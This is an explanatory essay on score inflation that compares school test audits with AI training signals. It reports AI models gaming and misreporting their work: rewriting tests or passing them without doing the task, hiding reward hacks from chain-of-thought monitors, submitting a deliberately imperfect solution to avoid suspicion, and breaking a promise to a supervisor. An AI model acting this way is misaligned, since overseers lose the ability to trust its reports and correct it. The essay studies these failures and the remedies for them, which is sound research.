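Suppose a district's average score has risen from 50 to 63, but pupils score only 60 on a secure retest three weeks later. Altered answers could explain the 3-point drop. If the retest used new questions, the drop could also be due to teachers having seen the original questions in advance. The remaining 10-point gain could come from learning, reallocation or coaching.

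This interpretation assumes that pupils try as hard on the retest and that forgetting and extra practice roughly cancel out. To check this, Chicago also retested randomly chosen classes, and their scores fell only slightly.

Suppose the district also uses a broader test as an audit measure, and its average has risen from 50 to 54. If the two tests have the same scale, about 4 of the 13 points probably reflect learning. The other 9 are specific to the official test, but they could come from altered answers, coaching or reallocation. Coaching can also raise scores on the audit test. If both tests are multiple choice, a pupil who has learned to eliminate wrong options will do better on both.

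Neither check alone tells the district what to do. If it had only the retest, it would find 3 false points and might credit the other 10 to learning. If it had only the audit, it would find 9 false points but wouldn't know whether to lock up the answer sheets or write a broader test. Together they split the gain into three parts:

altered answers and leaked questions = 63 − 60 = 3

coaching and reallocation = 60 − 54 = 6

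learning = 54 − 50 = 4

Separating coaching from reallocation takes a third check. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) explains that only coaching makes the scores on individual skills too high. The district could therefore ask about the tested skills in an unfamiliar way. If pupils scored 58 on those questions, 2 of the 6 points would come from coaching and 4 from reallocation.

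### When an audit misleads

The subtraction works because the invented tests share a scale and cover the same subject. Real audit tests rarely do both. Koretz and Béguin also point out that suitable audits are often missing or infrequent, and may exclude different pupils than the high-stakes test does. The American national assessment, for example, tests only three grades, and not every year.

Differences in content are the hardest problem to settle, and they also complicated the comparison of Chicago's two exams. After the No Child Left Behind Act, an official panel argued that any growth on the national assessment should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the two tests differed in format, difficulty and other ways. Koretz and Béguin rejected this argument. People who read a mathematics score usually care about mathematics, not the format of the questions, so a gain that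 disappears when the format changes is a reason to doubt the score.

Pupils may also make less effort on a test that doesn't count. If this lowers their audit scores by 5 points every year, the trend stays the same, so it is misleading only if effort changes. Researchers can check for low effort by giving some pupils a version of the official test that has no consequences. If their scores match their official ones, low effort is probably not a large problem.

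Regression to the mean, the tendency of lucky scores to fall back, creates false alarms when a district audits only the schools with the biggest gains. The district can allow for this by also auditing some schools that had equally large gains but gave no other reason for suspicion, as Chicago did in its retest.

An audit also stops being independent if it becomes a target. A district that starts paying for audit scores gives teachers a reason to study the audit. The national assessment is fairly well protected from this because it reports results for states and some large urban districts but not for individual schools or pupils.

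### State and national scores since 2009

A different weakness of the national assessment is that it tests only a sample of pupils. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared two-year changes in scores between 2009 and 2024 to find out how far state tests and the national assessment disagree after allowing for this. It used reading and mathematics results in grades 4 and 8 from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., but excluded cases where a state had changed its test or pass marks. It also excluded 2019 to 2022, a three-year gap that included the pandemic. This left 628 pairs of changes for the main estimate.

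On average, state scores rose by 0.045 standard deviations more than national scores every two years, and by 0.049 more since 2015. In that later period, state scores rose by an average of 0.041 every two years, while national scores fell by 0.008. A gain of 0.05 is small, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. But if the gap kept growing at that rate for ten years on an unchanged test, it would reach 0.25.

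The title of the study comes from an old joke that a person with one watch knows what time it is and a person with two is never sure. The model treats both tests as imperfect watches:

measured national change = true national change + error

measured state change = true state change + error

The national assessment typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, so a state's result depends partly on who happens to be in the sample. The size of this error is known. The researchers could therefore estimate how much of the variation between states was real:

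reliability = variation in true changes ÷ variation in measured changes

The national changes had a reliability of only 0.49 for the whole period and 0.38 since 2015. A reliability of 0.49 means that slightly more than half of the variation between states in measured two-year changes is noise. The typical error for one state was about 0.044 standard deviations, almost as large as the average gap between the two tests. A gap of 0.05 in one state over two years is therefore very weak evidence of inflation, though the average over hundreds of comparisons is fairly precise.

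Noise also makes the two tests seem to agree less than they do. The approximate relationship is

measured correlation = true correlation × √(national reliability × state reliability)

State tests cover nearly every pupil, so their estimated reliability was about 0.99. With a reliability of 0.49 for the national test, a true correlation of 0.47 would appear as about 0.33 in the raw figures.

The study's main estimates of the true correlation are 0.47 for the whole period and 0.61 since 2015. The range of 0.6 to 0.9 in its introduction comes from a further calculation for the later period only. State tests may contain errors that the main model leaves out. For example, states repeat some questions each year to put the new test on the same scale as the last, and the choice of questions can shift the results slightly. When Reardon and colleagues assumed more error of this kind, the reliability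 of the changes in state scores fell to as low as 0.48 and the estimated correlation rose to as much as 0.87. The average gap hardly moved, because random errors in both directions cancel out.

They call the gap "bias", meaning only that changes in state scores overstate changes in national ones. Some of the gap may be real progress on topics that a state's standards emphasise and the national assessment doesn't. Changes in effort or in which pupils take each test could also contribute. The gap was close to zero between 2011 and 2013 and 0.085 in the next two years, though only 26 comparisons were possible for that later period. The gap is about half the size that two earlier studies found for the 1990s and for 2003 to 2005. The data do not show how much of that fall, or of the remaining gap, is due to changes in score inflation.

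A state's own test can still help predict its national result. Since 2015, each additional 0.10 on a state's own test has gone with only about 0.022 on the national assessment. A state that gained 0.141 on its own test, which is 0.10 above the average, would have an expected national change of

−0.008 + 0.22 × 0.10 = 0.014

The typical error of such a prediction is 0.025, compared with 0.046 for the measured national change itself. An inflated score can therefore be a better guide than a noisy audit if it is suitably discounted. The right discount depends on past behaviour, though, and could change if schools found new ways to raise their state scores.

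### Audit questions inside the official test

Koretz and Béguin proposed mixing audit questions into the official test to avoid some of the problems of separate audits. They called this a self-monitoring assessment. Pupils answer all the questions on the same day, under the same supervision and with the same reasons to try.

The audit questions cover the same subject but avoid the patterns that teachers have learned to expect. For example, a test-preparation book for Massachusetts advised pupils to memorise two common sets of side lengths for right-angled triangles, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who knows them can often find the missing side without understanding Pythagoras' theorem. A suitable audit question would allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. To detect reallocation, other audit questions would cover topics in the subject that never appear on the test.

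Suppose pupils correctly answer 60 per cent of the ordinary questions and 50 per cent of the audit questions in the first year, and 72 and 54 per cent three years later. Scores have risen by 12 points on the ordinary questions and 4 on the audit questions, so up to 8 points of the ordinary gain may be inflation.

Deciding when to add the audit questions is hard. If the state includes them from the beginning, it has a baseline, but it doesn't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may get used to the audit questions too. If it waits three years, it can study the old tests and preparation books first, but it will see only the 18-point gap between 72 and 54, without knowing that 10 of those points were there from the start because the audit questions were harder.

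To compare one year's test with another, states usually repeat some questions and treat any improvement on them as a real improvement in ability. This does not solve the problem, because if teachers have coached pupils on those questions or similar ones, the inflation becomes part of the scale. A state could ask pupils elsewhere, who have not prepared for the test, to answer both kinds of question. But this is expensive, and those pupils may not try hard on difficult questions that don't count for them.

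An easier approach is to compare schools or pupils with one another. If the gap is 22 points where teachers are under heavy pressure and 16 elsewhere, the extra 6 points suggest inflation, even without a baseline. An earlier study in Kentucky made a similar comparison using repeated and new questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, new questions were somewhat harder relative to repeated ones in the schools with the largest gains, but reading showed no such pattern.

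The full method was first tried in New York. The state's average score on its own eighth-grade mathematics test had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as its average on the national test had in four, and its education officials had publicly called the state results misleading. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports three studies of the state's mathematics tests. The first added six audit questions to short tests that the state used to try out new material. The second added up to four to each version of the official test. The third used questions that the state itself had added, on previously untested topics, in response to concerns about inflation.

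They looked especially at pupils who had scored just below the proficiency mark the year before, because teachers had the clearest reason to prepare them for the test. In many of the trials, the gap between ordinary and audit questions was related to whether pupils had scored just below the mark and to school poverty, as the researchers expected. A number of trials found nothing, but with so few audit questions, and small samples of pupils in the first study, they could easily have missed real inflation.

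These results suggest that the method can detect inflation, but not reliably in the form tested. The researchers deliberately chose a state where scores were already known to be inflated, so the trials could not measure how often the method would report inflation where there was none. Koretz and Béguin also foresaw a political difficulty, because schools and officials all benefit from larger gains, and in the short run audit questions can only confirm the gains or make them look smaller.

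### The Lake Wobegon dispute

In the mid-1980s John Jacob Cannell, a doctor in rural West Virginia, heard local officials say that their pupils scored above the national average. He was sceptical, and found that every state using nationally normed tests made the same claim. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town in a radio show where "all the children are above average".

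Cannell blamed dishonest educators and lax security. Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and other testing researchers put more emphasis on teaching to the test under pressure. In *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, Phelps (2017) sided with Cannell and argued that the researchers had diverted attention from cheating.

The results that Phelps calls a mathematical impossibility can occur without coaching or cheating. The publisher of a normed test sets the "national average" by testing a sample of pupils in one year. If achievement then improves everywhere, every state can score above that old average. Old norms are therefore a third possible explanation for at least part of the effect.

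According to Phelps, the tests in Cannell's study carried no formal stakes. Districts often bought them ready-made, ran them without outside supervision and reused the same questions for years. He says that university admission tests and professional licensing exams, which have high stakes and tight security, show no score inflation. He concludes that lax security is "the necessary and sufficient condition" for inflation. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, he also argues that studies blaming high stakes leave out other variables.

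This disagreement is partly about words. Phelps says officials used the rising scores to claim credit for their management. If praise counts as a reward, the scores were already a target, even though no pupil could fail and no teacher could lose a job because of them.

The contrast with licensing exams is also weaker than it looks, because those exams differ from school tests in much more than security. A secure test can still be predictable enough for teachers to coach pupils for it. Phelps replies that long drilling in test formats doesn't work, and cites studies in which drilled pupils did worse than those who had ordinary lessons. That may be true of drilling in formats alone, but it doesn't rule out score gains from teaching only the topics that usually appear.

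The best evidence on the two explanations comes from a single district. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third graders in a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial test with another after 1986. The median school's mathematics score fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, and had recovered by 1990. The researchers then gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. In mathematics, the median school scored about four months lower on it than in 1986.

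The researchers scored the old test against its old norms both times, so newer norms could not explain this drop. Switching to newer norms lowered scores by only another month or two.

They also gave some pupils one of two further tests, which worked like the retest and the audit in the invented district. About 135 pupils took a parallel version of the district's current test, with different questions, a few weeks after the official one. Their scores were within two percentile points or one month of the official results. Other pupils took a test of the same content with less familiar kinds of question, including open-ended ones. They scored 15 percentile points below their official results in mathematics and 7 points below in reading. These gaps allow for the harder format, because the researchers had adjusted the test's scale using pupils in two other districts.

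If teachers had altered answers or taught the exact questions, scores on the parallel version should have fallen. Low effort should have lowered them too. Extra practice could have hidden a small fall, but probably not one of 15 points. Most of the difference on the less familiar test therefore seems to come from preparation that worked on both versions of the official test. This supports coaching or reallocation over lax security as the explanation.

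The study covers only one grade in one district, whose name remains secret, so Phelps is right that nobody can repeat it. It also can't show that the stakes caused the preparation. Later evidence on altered scores partly supports both sides. Suspected cheating in Chicago rose with the pressure on schools, while in New York the inflation of near-miss scores disappeared once outsiders did the marking.

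To settle the dispute about Cannell's states, researchers would have needed the same set of tests in a random sample of schools across those states. They could have rescored the official results against current norms, then given a new version of each test under outside supervision, and finally given a different test of the same subject. A large drop in scores at the second step would have supported Cannell, and one at the third would have supported Koretz. To learn whether stakes mattered, they would also have needed to compare districts with different stakes but the same test security.

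Even then, some cases would have been hard to classify. If a district reused the same questions every year and a teacher drilled them, that was both a security failure and a form of coaching. The scores would be better evidence of how the pupils got the answers right than of why the teacher had chosen that lesson. One teacher might have copied the questions from last year's test, while another might have found them in a colleague's worksheet and thought they were good practice. Both classes would do well on the old questions and badly on new ones. To tell the teachers apart, someone would have to find out what each of them knew, or change the incentive and see who kept drilling those questions.

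## Where the same failures appear in training signals for AI systems

AI developers also attach rewards to measures. A developer wants a model to give helpful answers and write working programs, but nobody can check millions of answers by hand during training. The developer therefore relies on a *training signal*, a score that a learning algorithm uses to adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

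### How an answer gets a score

Some scores come from a *reward model*, a second model that developers train on human judgements so that it can predict them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied a common version of this method. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, the reward model learns to give a higher number to the kind of answer people pick. A standard formula turns the numbers into a prediction:

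chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people would choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Once the reward model is trained, the developer doesn't need a person to judge each answer. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

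Other scores come from automatic tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers such "verifiable rewards" for mathematics, code, science and networks. In a programming task, for instance, the developer can run the model's program on test cases and give it 1 point if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.

Both methods have the same parts as the school district's bonus scheme.

| | School district | Reward model | Coding test |
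|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The district | The developer | The developer |
| Agent | The teacher | The language model in training | The language model in training |
| Goal | Children who read well | Answers that help people | Software that does what the user asked |
| Metric | Test scores | Predicted human preference | Whether the program passes |
| A route around the goal | Coaching | Padding an answer | A program that works only on the tested cases |

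Developers can also use a reward model to select answers, by having the language model write 20 and keeping the one with the highest score. Training, by contrast, is an intervention, because it changes which answers the model will write.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Suppose people prefer informative answers, and each useful fact in the examples they judge takes about 50 words. A reward model that gives a point for every fact and one that gives a point for every 50 words would then predict people's choices equally well. If the developer ends up with the one that counts words, the language model can earn 4 extra points by adding 200 words of padding. This is a causal proxy failure because informativeness had made answers both longer and better, and training then increased their length without adding information.

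Gao and colleagues described this case in 2022, along with an extremal version in which longer answers really are better within the range that people judged, but stop getting better beyond it. They had seen trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

They wrote that the causal failure would also appear when a developer selects answers by their score, but by Garrabrant's test it should mostly disappear in that case. Among answers an untrained model has already written, longer ones still tend to contain more facts, so choosing them is a reasonable way to get more facts. This correlation breaks down when training gives the model a new way to make its answers longer.

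A confident tone could cause the same trouble. People who know a subject often write about it confidently, so judges who pick accurate answers will pick many confident ones. If the reward model rewards the tone itself, training can raise the score by removing "I'm not sure" from answers that should include it.

A bias towards agreeing with the user may be harder to detect. Suppose judges simply like answers that agree with them. A reward model that favours agreement then predicts their choices correctly, and the error is in treating those choices as a measure of good answers. The developer could ask the same judges to check the trained model and find nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

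### How far the score can rise

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as language models are optimised more strongly against a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in their place and called its scores the "gold" standard. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

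The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small reward model's score went on rising. When they picked the best of many answers, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. The number α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gold score reaches its peak of 2.5 at a distance of 5, drops to 1.6 at a distance of 8, and is back to zero at 10. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could push against them for longer before the answers got worse.

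Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to extremal failure, meaning that training had pushed the answers outside the range in which the small reward model was accurate. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Luck makes a district's top scorers look better than they are, but a stricter cut-off still selects better readers. Gao and colleagues show that, in the same way, selecting harder on a reward model's score still yields better answers if the model's errors are well-behaved noise.

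The experiment leaves out mistakes that human judges make, because its gold standard was a model. Gao and colleagues also did not expect it to include adversarial failure, because their language models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could use such strategies.

### Programs that pass without solving the task

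*Reward hacking* means that an AI model gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want. It is hard to count in ordinary programming tasks because a program that passes the tests may solve the problem or may be written only to pass them, and someone has to read the code to find out.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by making it impossible to pass honestly. They took tasks from two existing sets of programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In some tasks they changed one expected result, so that a test might require 3 where the instructions implied 2. In others they kept the correct test and added a second that contradicted it. They told the models that the instructions took priority over the tests. Any program that passed had therefore broken the instructions, and the share that passed was the cheating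 rate.

On realistic repairs to large pieces of software, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in which one expected test result had been changed and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On short self-contained problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9 per cent. More capable models generally cheated more on the software repairs, although Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some models rewrote the tests despite being told not to, much as a teacher might correct students' answer sheets. Others left the tests alone and wrote programs that satisfied them without doing the job.

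The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. With the loosest instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the tasks with contradictory tests. When the instructions told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, the rate was 1 per cent. The loosest instructions asked for a program that followed the specification and also passed every test, so some of the 92 per cent may reflect an impossible request more than a disposition to cheat. But GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the instructions no longer asked them to pass the tests. Wording mattered less on the software repairs, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate only from 54 to 66 per cent.

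These rates come from tasks that a program could pass only by cheating, so they don't show how often the same models cheat when they could pass honestly, just as Campbell's collection of scandals could not show how common distortion was. Models do seem to cheat more after failing, though. The average rate across all the models rose from 33 to 38 per cent when a model could see which tests it had failed and try again.

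Reward hacking has also occurred in tests that were not designed to be impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026 and found that the model had used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

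There is evidence that reward hacking can spread beyond programming tests, which makes it harder for a developer to tolerate. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to reward hack on tasks where this did only minor harm. The rate of successful hacking then rose from 28 to 78 per cent on tasks where it would do serious harm. When they trained models only on tasks without any oversight, hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the experiment shows only that reward hacking carries over to worse versions of the same situation. Højmark and colleagues cite other experiments in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

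### Training on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text can reveal how they reached the answer. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reported that a second model, even a weaker one, could detect reward hacking by reading this reasoning. This could be far more effective than watching only the first model's actions and answers. Developers can use the reasoning as an audit measure, and it has been informative partly because the training signal did not depend on it.

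Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a small training run to estimate the effect of putting training pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the run only by the words in the model's reasoning would have thought that it was hacking less.

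The crime figures in Washington had the same structure:

visible hacks = hacks × share that the reasoning mentions

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features of the solutions, 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

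On this estimate, the hacks a reader could see fell by about a tenth, while hidden hacks roughly quadrupled. Counting the words that revealed a shortcut was an even worse guide than counting visible hacks, because the model could discuss a shortcut while using fewer of those words.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. This was only one small run, and other models may respond differently.

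The model may not have been trying to hide anything. If training penalizes reasoning that mentions a shortcut, leaving out a few words raises the score immediately, while solving a hard problem honestly takes skill the model may not have. The algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score, including taking the shortcut without mentioning it. This is the first of Campbell's two laws, in which the indicator stops being reliable. The increase in hacking does not prove the second, because hacking might also have increased without the pressure on the reasoning.

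The amount of optimisation pressure probably matters. In the OpenAI experiments, rewarding agents partly on a monitor's assessment of their reasoning made them more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimisation was light. Researchers had already worried about heavier pressure. In July 2025, about forty of them, from several leading AI companies and other organisations, published a paper that called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety (TNW, 2026).

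Anthropic has accidentally trained on its models' reasoning more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that this gave a misleading picture of the models, because bad behaviour could look unintentional if the reasoning no longer revealed the intention. It adds that later models could inherit the problem by learning from the earlier models' reasoning. It acknowledges that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not rely much on their reasoning.

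Once developers suspect that an indicator has become unreliable, improvements in it are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed one model, o3, through part of its training. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, falsification fell from 95.2 per cent in a late version from before safety training to 0.7 per cent in the released version. Reasoning about how somebody might be scoring or watching the model fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the scoring.

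### Whether the model is responding to its grader

An adversarial failure requires an agent that knows the metric, but training can produce reward hacking without one. Suppose a model writes thousands of programs, and a few pass by luck because the tests have a gap. The training algorithm makes programs like those more common, and after many rounds the model routinely exploits the gap, even if nothing inside it represents a test or a score. The district that kept renewing its highest-scoring contractors got drilling in much the same way, though no contractor set out to game the test.

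A more capable model might instead work out what its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, is likely to reward, and act accordingly. The two models could submit identical programs, but the developer would need to respond to them differently. If the developer closes the gap in the tests, the first model's habit no longer earns reward, and the problem returns only if the model happens on another gap during training. The second model can look for a new gap immediately, and can behave well wherever it expects somebody to check.

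A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it is gaming a test strategically or out of habit. Anthropic found that a version of its Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to a test's correct answers, and had then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is difficult to explain as blind habit. But a model can also respond to a grader without writing about it. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs that it was representing a grader, although neither the task nor the reasoning mentioned one. When they suppressed such a representation in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation had been affecting what the model did.

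Højmark and colleagues, who collected these examples, devised a test in which they change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The test doesn't rely on the model's reasoning or require access to its internals. To change the model's beliefs, they train it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents that describe the grader's preferences as fact. They do this rather than simply tell the model what the grader wants, because it might not believe them or might recognise the statement as a test.

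They make two copies of the model. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in programs and company leaders who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The choice has no effect on how a program runs. They then compare how often the two copies use double quotation marks:

gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the leaders prefer them

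If the first copy uses them in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developer would have a negative gap. The documents have to contrast the grader's preferences with somebody else's because a helpful model that learned only about the grader might assume users wanted the same thing and change its style to please them.

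To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders, then used the method to try to tell which was which. This mostly worked, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

They then applied the method to four stages of o3's training, all without safety training. The model's preference for the grader over users or company leaders grew as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed much less. This trend was clear in two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed in the other two.

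They also tested a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the second column the late model looks more honest than the early one, but the first column shows that its honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would be rewarded. A developer who saw only the second column might think that training had improved the model's character.

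The method can also distinguish models that have learned to reward hack. On one point of programming style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave 2 and 15 points, so the strength of the effect varies a great deal between models.

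It therefore seems reasonable to count a model as an agent to the extent that its behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. By this standard, the late version of o3 was much more of an agent than the early one in these tasks, though the answer can differ for other kinds of task. The standard doesn't identify the model's ultimate goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek reward for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and their test gives the same result in both cases.

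A model can also respond to a grader without successfully cheating it. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more and more about scoring and oversight during the part of training it studied, but the observed rate of successful reward hacking across the training tasks stayed very low. Likewise, a teacher can think constantly about the exam and still teach the subject, if that is the best way to raise scores.

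### Where the comparison with teachers breaks down

Training an AI model changes the model itself. Rewarding a shortcut strengthens whatever in the model produced it, which can affect later tasks that carry no reward. A bonus changes what a teacher does at work, but she already has aims of her own, such as keeping her job or helping a child to graduate, and she can coach her pupils for the test while still believing that coaching is a waste of time. The closest school equivalent to training a model is the gradual selection of contractors who drill their pupils.

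A bad training signal is more dangerous than a bad bonus in one respect, because training changes the model itself, while a district can cancel a bonus and still have the same teachers. Developers also have an opportunity that school districts lack, since a good signal might produce a model disposed to do the work properly. Researchers are trying to make these changes predictable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

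The contrast between teachers and models is less sharp for models that take their own training into account. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that one model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting aims it thought its developer shared. A model with worse aims could use the same reasoning and behave well during training to keep those aims from changing. It would then resemble a teacher who arrives with her own aims, except that the model's aims would have come from earlier training.

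Developers can also run much better experiments. Chicago could not rerun its schools from 1996 without the promotion rule, so Jacob had to estimate what would have happened from earlier trends and other cities. A developer can save a copy of a model, train it twice with one change to the signal between runs, and compare the results. Ashton did this on a small scale when he trained the dog's two learning algorithms both with the air pressure hidden and with it visible. Google's comparison of runs with and without access to the reasoning was less tidy, but still closer to an experiment than any of the evidence from the English hospitals.

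But repeating a run at full scale is expensive, and a small model's result may not hold for a large one. The comparison also assumes that the model doesn't treat the experiment as a special case. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a stated conflict between user and grader as a test and answered accordingly. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

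Jacob and Levitt could find suspicious classes in Chicago because each teacher decided separately whether to cheat, and most did not. Developers lack this advantage because they may run thousands of copies of a single model. If that model has learned to exploit a gap in the tests, every copy may do so, leaving no majority of honest results to make the cheating stand out.

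## Choosing remedies for a training signal by mechanism

A developer who finds that a training signal has gone wrong can secure the grader, broaden the range of tasks, repair the reward model or change what the model learns from cheating. Each remedy fixes one kind of failure and can leave the others in place, so the developer first needs to know how much each kind of failure contributed to the gain in score.

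### Twenty points on a coding test

Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and scores them with automatic tests. The share of tasks that the model passes rises from 60 to 80 per cent. During training, the model could reach the files that held the tests and the results. The developer now runs the same tests behind a protected grader, on a separate machine that the model can't reach, and the model passes 76 per cent. On fresh tasks from the whole range of work that users will want, it passes 66 per cent. The 20 points then split as follows:

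altered tests or results = 80 − 76 = 4

gains limited to the training tests = 76 − 66 = 10

improvement across the whole range = 66 − 60 = 6

This assumes that the original model would have passed 60 per cent in all three settings. If the fresh tasks are harder and it would have passed only 57 per cent of them, the real improvement is 9 points and the gain limited to the training tests is 7. The model must also make the same effort each time, with the same instructions, time and number of attempts, and must not act differently when it recognises an evaluation. The protected grader must score honest programs as the old one did. If the new machine lacks software that some of them need, the missing software causes part of the 4-point drop.

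The remedy for the 4 points is a grader that the model can't change. The remedy for the 10 points is broader and less predictable tasks, and test cases that the model hasn't seen, because a program that stores the expected answers will pass on either machine. The 6 points are the reason to keep training with tests. The split doesn't show whether the model knew what it was doing. If it did, closing these gaps may only lead it to look for others.

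### Protecting the grader

*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* includes the simplest protection, which is to stop the model from editing the test cases. The answers need protection too, because an agent repairing software may find the published fix and copy it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a recent model's developers removed leaked solutions from their training environments and restricted access to others. They then had a separate "hack agent" look for remaining weaknesses, repaired what it found and ran it again, until it could no longer find an exploit in any environment. This method depends on the hack agent's ability, and a model that improves during training may find an exploit that the agent missed.

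Closing the gaps can also reduce misbehaviour outside the training task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a language model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by storing the expected answers. Models that learned these tricks also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one where they could frame a human colleague for breaking the law. Models trained on a patched version of the same problems did not learn the tricks and misbehaved much less in those situations.

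Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour. But even a perfectly secure grader would remove only the 4 points. It would correctly record that a program had passed a narrow set of tests, just as Chicago's guarded retest accurately scored pupils whose teachers had coached them.

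### Teaching a reward model what matters

Automatic tests can't score an essay or a piece of advice, so developers use reward models, which may reward length or a confident tone instead of quality. To correct this, developers need to train the reward model on comparisons in which the shorter or less confident answer is the better one. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't help if the longer answer is usually better in those too, and securing the machine that runs the reward model doesn't address the problem.

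*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome for creating such examples. The researchers asked a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. The model then rewrote answers to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

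A rewrite can still change other things. Adding facts, for example, usually makes an answer longer. So Crome also takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. A long and a short explanation of photosynthesis are equally useless to somebody asking about income tax, and the reward model learns to treat them as a tie. For each tie, training minimises

tie loss = −½ × [log(chance that A wins) + log(chance that B wins)]

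The loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when each answer has a 50 per cent chance. If the long answer scores 2 points more than the short one, the loss rises to about 1.13, so training pushes the scores together. The developer doesn't need to list length, tone or formatting as things to ignore.

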